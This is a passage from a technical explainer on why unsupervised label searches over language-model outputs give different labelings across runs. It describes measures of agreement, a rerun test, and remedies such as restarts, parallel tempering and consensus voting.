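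This takes a lot of data, because the two scores are close. Splitting the right-hand cluster gives an average squared distance of 0.823, and splitting the left-hand one gives 0.843. By a rough calculation, about 45% of samples with 100 points would still favor splitting the left-hand cluster, compared with about 10% of samples with 10,000 points and almost none with 100,000.

*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) argues that stability is more useful than the theorem suggests because k-means, in practice, doesn't always find the best clustering. If there are two well-separated clusters and k is 3, two of the starting centers usually land in one cluster and the third in the other. The centers tend to stay there, so the starting positions determine which cluster k-means splits. Runs then disagree even if one split has a slightly better score. If k is 2 and each cluster gets one starting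 center, every run finds the two clusters.

In this case, getting stuck helps reveal that the number of clusters, k, is wrong. The proof covers only two bell-shaped clusters on a line, with carefully chosen starting centers. Von Luxburg expects the result to hold more widely when k is correct or too large. When k is too small, wrong results can be stable or unstable.

### What carries over to language models

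Near-ties in label search might arise from something like the building blocks in networks. Suppose a dataset covers 20 unrelated subjects, and labels on one subject do little to help predict labels on another. Inverting all the labels on one subject would then barely reduce mutual predictability, because the model would predict them mainly from each other. With 20 subjects, there are 2^20, or about a million, ways to choose which ones to invert. Two runs could split each subject's examples into the same two groups and still disagree on half of the labels overall. This is an analogy rather than an experimental result, but checking agreement separately for each subject would reveal the pattern.

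LDA uses only word counts and modularity uses only links, so neither can score one name for a group above another. A pretrained language model can, because it gives higher scores to labelings that use "True" and "False" with their usual meanings. If it does so on each subject, every inverted block lowers the score, and most of the million alternatives are no longer near-ties.

But a slight preference can also make a wrong answer perfectly stable, as moving from 50% to 51% did in the clustering example.

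Repeating a label search with new seeds is also a weaker test than the test in the clustering theory, which draws new data for each run. If the data and the score stay fixed and a single labeling scores best, a perfect search returns that labeling with every seed, even if a few different examples would have changed the result.

The older scores are also more regular. The modularity of a partition is an exact number, and LDA's score doesn't depend on the order of the documents, whereas a label search's score can depend on the order of the prompt. Modularity also has a simple formula, which let Good and colleagues work out how many near-ties to expect. Without such a formula for a language model's score, researchers have to run searches to find near-ties.

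That takes far more computing with a language model than in the older fields. In the experiment by Magsarjav and colleagues, one LDA fit redrew about 200,000 topics in each of 1,000 rounds, or 200 million redraws in total. A language model that made 100 redraws a second would need 23 days for one such fit, and the experiment included 2,500 fits for each kind of topic and each number of topics.

Arthur's method estimates how many partitions share each score. It typically divides the range of scores into 200 intervals and visits each at least 10,000 times, so it scores at least two million partitions. Each step is quick because moving one node changes only a few terms of the modularity formula. Scoring two million labelings of 256 examples by mutual predictability would take about 512 million passes through a language model, roughly the number needed for 15,000 complete ICM searches of the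 same size.

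## How can stability be tested and improved?

To test whether a label search is stable, we have to run it several times and compare the labels. Comparing accuracy is not enough, even with golden labels. Two True/False labelings with the same accuracy $a$ (50% or more) can agree on as few as $2a-1$ of the examples. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on $a^2 + (1-a)^2$.

| Accuracy of both runs | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if mistakes are independent | Highest possible agreement |
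|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 100% |
| 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 60% | 20% | 52% | 100% |

In practice, models with similar accuracy can disagree on many examples. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained the language model RoBERTa-large on standard tasks, using five random seeds for each task, and compared the answers of every pair of models. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy was about 85% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two models gave different answers to 5% of the questions on average. On WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the standard deviation was under 3 points, but the models disagreed on 21% of the examples. These models all learned from gold labels, so runs of a label search could well differ more.

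### Measuring agreement between runs

Here are three made-up runs on eight examples, with T for True and F for False. The scores are ICM scores.

| Run | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | F | T | T | F | F | T | F | −140 |
| 2 | T | F | T | T | F | F | F | F | −165 |
| 3 | F | T | F | F | T | T | F | F | −143 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of examples with the same label in both runs. Runs 1 and 2 agree on seven of the eight examples, and runs 1 and 3 on only one. If we swap True and False throughout run 3, it also agrees with run 1 on seven. Runs 1 and 3 sorted the examples into nearly the same groups but gave the groups opposite names. *Cohort Organized Learning* (O'Shea and Monzani, 2026) calls matching up names from different labelings the label correspondence problem. In label search the names matter, so it makes sense to report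 agreement both before and after the swap.

Choosing the better of the two versions also inflates agreement. With that choice, two random labelings agree on about 64% of examples when there are eight, and about 52% when there are 256.

Runs can also agree by chance because one label is common. If two runs each label 95% of the examples False at random, they agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of *chance-corrected agreement*, allows for this:

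$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = t_1 t_2 + (1-t_1)(1-t_2)$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the shares of True labels in the two runs. Kappa is 1 for identical labelings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If both runs label everything False, kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero), so it helps to check the share of True labels first.

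| Runs | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement after the swap | Kappa after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 87.5% | 0.75 | No swap needed | No swap needed |
| 1 and 3 | 12.5% | −0.75 | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 25% | −0.60 | 75% | 0.53 |

An example's *flip rate* is the share of runs that don't give it its most common label. Without the swap, examples a to g all have a flip rate of one third, and only h looks stable. After the swap, a to f have a flip rate of zero, while g and h have one third. So h, which looked the most stable before the swap, is one of the two examples on which the groupings differ.

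The *score gap* is the difference between two runs' final scores on the same examples. If a new prompt order typically moves each score by 2 or 3 points, the gap of 3 between runs 1 and 3 could come from prompt order alone, and the two labelings are nearly tied. The gap of 25 between runs 1 and 2 is too large for prompt order to explain. These two runs differ only on example g, so switching g to run 1's label would have raised run 2's score by 25 points, and run 2 must have stopped too early or never proposed that change.

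With more than two runs, we can average the agreement over all pairs or count the examples on which every run agrees. The second measure gets stricter as the number of runs grows. If each run independently differs from the usual label on 5% of the examples, two runs agree on 90.5% of them, but 20 runs all agree on only 36%.

In *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026) applied a measure of the stricter kind to 127 optimization problems from software engineering. With default settings, 20 repeated runs gave similar enough predictions on 364 of 12,700 test cases. Better settings raised this nearly fivefold, to 1,740 cases (still just 13.7%), while the standard deviation of the error fell by only 22%. They conclude that the data itself limits stability, partly because many different models fit it about equally well, and recommend reporting stability alongside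 performance.

### A rerun test

A new seed changes the starting labels, the visiting order and the random acceptance decisions all at once. To separate their effects, the program needs a different random number generator for each, so that we can change one and keep the others fixed. The data, model, prompt wording and settings stay the same throughout. The test then has six steps:

1. Repeat one run exactly. Hardware can introduce tiny numerical differences, and ICM will propose a different label if one of them moves a probability across 0.5.
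2. Score one finished labeling with ten or more prompt orders. This needs no new search and shows how large a score gap has to be before it means anything.
3. Keep the same starting examples but reverse all their labels.
4. Go back to the original starting labels and change the visiting order. ICM's order depends partly on which labels it accepts, so for this step it is simplest to fix a list of examples in advance.
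5. Change only the order of the examples in the prompts that the search uses.
6. Change every seed at once, which shows the total variation a user would see.

The opposite starts in step 3 require no golden labels. Wen and colleagues needed golden labels to set up their golden and entirely wrong starts, and they compared only the resulting accuracy. If three of the eight labels in one start are right, five are right in the opposite start, so at least one of the two starts always has four or more right. If both runs reach the same labeling, the starting labels probably don't decide the result. A harder test is to reverse every label in a finished labeling and continue the search from there.

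Gibbs sampling keeps changing labels even in a run that works perfectly, so we should also compare labelings from different runs with labelings taken far apart in the same run. In the Curie-Weiss model with a coupling of 1.5, two labelings from one run agree on about 87% of the examples, while labelings from two runs stuck on opposite sides agree on only 13%. If agreement between runs is clearly lower than agreement within them, the runs still depend on their starting points.

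| Result | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Labels differ, and so do scores, by more than the prompt order explains | Failed search in the lower-scoring runs | Restarts or a better search |
| Labels differ, but scores are within the range that the prompt order explains | Near-tie | Averaging over prompt orders, then trusted labels |
| Labels change with the prompt order but not with the start or visiting order | The score depends on the prompt order | Averaging over prompt orders |
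| Labels agree even from opposite starts but conflict with labels people trust | Wrong target, or a poor local optimum that every run reaches | Scoring a corrected labeling |

In the last case, someone can correct the labels as far as possible and score the result. If the corrected labeling scores higher, the search failed to find it. If it scores lower, the target is wrong.

A handful of runs can easily miss an alternative labeling. If one run in ten ends in a different labeling, five runs will all miss it 59% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires 29 runs. Testing on fewer examples takes less compute, since the number of passes through the model grows with the square of the dataset's size. Sixteen ICM searches on 64 examples take about as many passes as one search on 256. But a small test can make the search look more stable than it is. In the Curie-Weiss model at a coupling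 of 1.5, the escape factor is about 1,600 for 64 labels and more than 6 trillion for 256.

Tests of a remedy should use the same data with and without it. Qiu and colleagues did something similar in their 100-seed experiment. They ran all four settings on each seed's questions, so a hard set affected every setting.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Few of the remedies below have evidence from label search itself.

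| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | Failed search | One full search per restart | Mahbub and colleagues used them on label search but didn't report the benefit |
| Slower cooling | Failed search | Many more updates | Carried over from annealing |
| Parallel tempering | Failed search | One search per copy | Tested on language models' written answers |
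| Changing linked labels together | Failed search | Scoring more labelings | ICM does this for pairs; larger groups come from network partitioning |
| Averaging over prompt orders | Unreliable scores | One extra scoring per order | Carried over from work on prompts |
| Consensus across runs | Scattered mistakes | Several full searches | Tested on probes |
| Trusted labels | Near-tie or wrong target | People's time | Mahbub and colleagues fixed labels during a search, with one seed; also tested on probes |

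Qiu and colleagues also reduced collapse and variation between seeds by drawing half the labels from the initial context. Any remedy needs to be compared with the simple methods of Shrivastava and colleagues, which came close to golden labels without a long search.

### Restarts

If a run has a probability $p$ of reaching the wanted basin, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent runs reaches it is

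$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.5$, four runs have a 94% chance of reaching it. Passing 90% takes 22 runs with $p = 0.1$ and 230 runs with $p = 0.01$.

The usual rule is to keep the highest-scoring labeling from several runs. This helps only if the wanted labeling scores higher than the others. Suppose that 80% of runs find the wanted labeling and 20% find a wrong one with a higher score. More runs then tend to improve the score but make the result less likely to be right. A single run is right 80% of the time, but with ten runs there is an 89% chance that at least one finds the wrong labeling, which the rule will keep.

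Prompt order makes the choice among finished labelings partly a matter of luck, so the program should score them all again with the same set of orders. A version that uses less compute would label only the first 32 examples from many starts and continue from the best. Sixty-four of these short runs take about as many passes as one ICM search over 256 examples. Most of the variation in the urn model arises early, but a high score on 32 examples may not predict a good final labeling.

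### Slower cooling and parallel tempering

In the sauces example, slower cooling helps but takes many more updates. A jump from β = 1 to β = 4 leaves about 30% of runs at mayonnaise on both dishes, while the long-run share is 69%. A few hundred thousand updates at β = 2 would raise this 30% to 43%. Reaching 56% would take tens of millions of updates at β = 3, or several days at 100 updates a second. Slower cooling would help less for ICM, because the program would still propose only the most probable label.

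*Parallel tempering* runs several copies of the search at once, each at its own fixed β. Copies with a low β move around freely, and copies with a high β concentrate on the most probable labelings. From time to time, two neighboring copies consider swapping their complete labelings. If $y_f$ is the labeling in the copy with the lower β and $y_s$ the one in the copy with the higher β, the program accepts the swap with probability

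$$\min\left(1,\ \left[\frac{P(y_f)}{P(y_s)}\right]^{\beta_s - \beta_f}\right)$$

where $P$ is the model's probability for the whole labeling. If the low-β copy has found the more probable labeling, the program always accepts. *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2026) describes this as a classical method for distributions on which plain Gibbs sampling would be inefficient, and illustrates how it helps a sampler cross the improbable region between two peaks.

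Two copies are enough for the sauces, one at β = 1 and one at β = 4. Suppose both start at mustard and ketchup. The first copy reaches mayonnaise on both dishes after about 700 updates, and the next swap passes that combination to the second copy. The second copy would have needed 3.7 billion updates on its own. The program accepts the opposite swap, which would take mayonnaise away from the second copy, about 20% of the time. These acceptance rates keep the long-run share at 69%.

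In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied parallel tempering to language models' answers to math, science and coding problems, and it substantially improved on sampling with a single copy. Copies with very different powers (the paper's equivalent of β) rarely swap, and copies with very similar powers waste computing. The researchers recommend spacing the powers so that every neighboring pair has the same swap acceptance rate.

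Their swaps need no extra passes because the program already calculates each answer's probability when generating it. Gibbs sampling over labels never calculates the probability of a complete labeling, so each swap would need two extra passes, one for each labeling. This is little computation compared with running the copies.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues also found a problem that swaps can't fix. An earlier sampler could shorten an answer but not lengthen it again. In a toy case with answers of at most two tokens, the distance between its output and the correct distribution settled at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they made the changes reversible, the distance shrank towards zero. ICM's proposals are also one-way, so it makes more sense to add parallel tempering to Gibbs sampling than to ICM.

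Label search may also need copies with β below 1. Theodoropoulos and colleagues use powers of 1 and above, which works for the sauces because a run at β = 1 crosses over fairly often. In the Curie-Weiss model with a coupling of 1.5 and 100 labels, even a run at β = 1 needs about 115 million updates to cross. The two stable states disappear only when β falls below 0.67, which brings the coupling under 1. A copy at β = 0.6 would move freely, but its labelings would be so much less probable than those at β = 1 that the two copies would almost never swap. The program would need several copies in between, and each would add as much computation as another search.

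### Changing linked labels together

ICM's repair step handles contradictory pairs of labels. A program could also change larger groups at once, as some network-partitioning searches do. A group could be all the labels on one subject, or all the labels on which two earlier runs disagree.

The simplest larger change is to reverse every label in a group and compare the scores. Reversing a whole labeling requires only one extra scoring, so it is worth trying at the end of every run. In the Curie-Weiss model with 256 labels and a coupling of 1.5, single-label changes would take about 6 million years to make the same reversal.

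A program can also redraw a group one label at a time, showing the model the labels outside the group and those it has already redrawn. This preserves the dependence between the new labels, which the faster variant of Gibbs sampling loses by redrawing many labels independently. At β = 1, if the chain rule holds, this gives an exact joint draw for the whole group.

At higher β, the new labels need a correction. In the sauces example at β = 4, the program would choose a burger sauce first and then a sauce for the fries. It would propose mayonnaise on both only 22% of the time, because mayonnaise is a slightly less likely burger sauce than mustard. Theodoropoulos and colleagues handle the same problem in written answers. Their program keeps the beginning of an answer, rewrites the rest, and accepts the new version with a probability that corrects for the bias in the proposals. With that correction,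 a run that starts at mustard and ketchup reaches mayonnaise on both after about five redraws of the pair, and mayonnaise on both has the correct long-run share of 69%.

Reversing a group of labels together helps only if the group contains the right labels. If the group mixes examples that belong to different patterns, reversing them will nearly always lower the score.

### Averaging the score over prompt orders

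If the program averages a labeling's score over $m$ random prompt orders, the random part of the error shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. In the earlier example with 100 labels, a new order typically changed the score by 5 or 6 points. Averaging over 16 orders would reduce this to about 1.4. Scoring competing labelings with the same 16 orders also helps, because an order that lowers one score may lower the other too.

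Averaging also makes coherence easier to define. If the chain rule fails, the number from a single order is somewhat arbitrary, but the average over all possible orders is still well defined.

For a labeling of 256 examples that fit in one prompt, averaging the score over 16 orders takes 16 passes for coherence and 4,096 for mutual predictability. Averaging throughout an ICM search of that size would raise the minimum from about 33,000 passes to more than 500,000. Averaging only at the end, when comparing finished labelings, takes far fewer passes.

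Averaging removes noise, but it won't free a stuck run or remove any bias that is the same in every order, such as a preference for a more salient concept.

### Consensus across runs

A majority vote gives each example the label that most runs gave it. If three runs are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are independent, the vote is 97.2% accurate. If the runs all make the same mistakes, the vote is still 90% accurate.

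If every run follows a rule that two claims can't both be True, a majority vote over an odd number of runs follows it too. For the vote to label both claims True, more than half of the runs would have to label the first True, and more than half would have to label the second True. At least one run would then have labeled both True, which the rule forbids.

A majority vote across runs can produce a labeling that follows no concept. If three runs perfectly follow three unrelated concepts, such as correctness, political leaning and cautious wording, the majority label matches each of them on only 75% of the examples. It is therefore safer to sort the runs into groups that agree with each other, after checking for swapped label names, and vote within each group. Scoring the consensus is a useful check, because one that scores well below the runs it combines is probably a mixture of concepts.

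Canavan and colleagues took a similar approach, combining probes into consensus-weighted ensembles, but these overcame a competing feature only some of the time. Rewarding runs for agreeing is riskier than voting afterwards. O'Shea and Monzani trained five small neural networks to agree on how to sort 64 points into three clusters. The easiest way to agree was to put every point in the same cluster, and the networks did so until the researchers changed the training to discourage it.

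### A few trusted labels

Once the runs have formed groups, a few labels that people are sure about can help to choose between them. If one labeling is 90% accurate and the other is its exact inverse, comparing them with a single trusted label identifies the right one 90% of the time, and going by the majority of five trusted labels does so 99% of the time.

The examples on which the two labelings disagree are the most informative, since exactly one labeling is right on each. Suppose one labeling follows correctness, the other follows an unrelated concept, and each matches its concept on 90% of the examples. The first labeling is then right on 90% of the disagreements, so five trusted labels are again enough to pick it 99% of the time. If the two concepts give the same label on 80% of the examples, the first labeling is right on only 76% of the disagreements, and the chance of picking it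 with five labels falls to about 91%.

This works when the runs fall into two or three groups. If there were a hundred different labelings and five trusted labels, several of the labelings would probably match all five by luck.

The effect of using trusted labels during the search is harder to predict. When Mahbub and colleagues fixed one correct label per fold, accuracy fell in six of nine cases. *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) reports a related problem in image classification, comparing methods that learn from a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. With 100 labels for the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a method that trains on its own confident predictions reached 9.8% accuracy, while the paper's own method reached 39.2%. The first method quickly overfitted the 100 labels, became overconfident, and then trained mostly on its own mistakes.

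Trusted labels kept out of the search can also show when to stop it. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early, keeping β moderate or using fewer examples when coherence rises at the expense of accuracy. All of these require a way to measure accuracy. In the attempt to reproduce ICM on Alpaca, label accuracy fell from about 75% to 46%. On twenty examples with trusted labels, the search would have labeled about 15 correctly at the peak and 9 at the end, a drop someone would probably have noticed.

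Because people may be unable to judge any examples from the real task, Canavan and colleagues tried labels from a much easier one, comparing the sizes of numbers. They tested a probe trained only on these comparisons at detecting malicious computer commands. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time. No other method that worked without labels from the real task exceeded 75% when 99% or all of the training sequences were safe. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same approach reached only 67%. On the political statements in LIAR, a probe trained this way still followed political leaning more closely than correctness. Training a probe on the easy labels and the CCS loss together didn't fix this either.

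Within a single dataset, people can label the clearest examples most reliably, but every run may already agree on those. If the runs differ only on claims that no one can check, trusted labels can't be used to choose between them.
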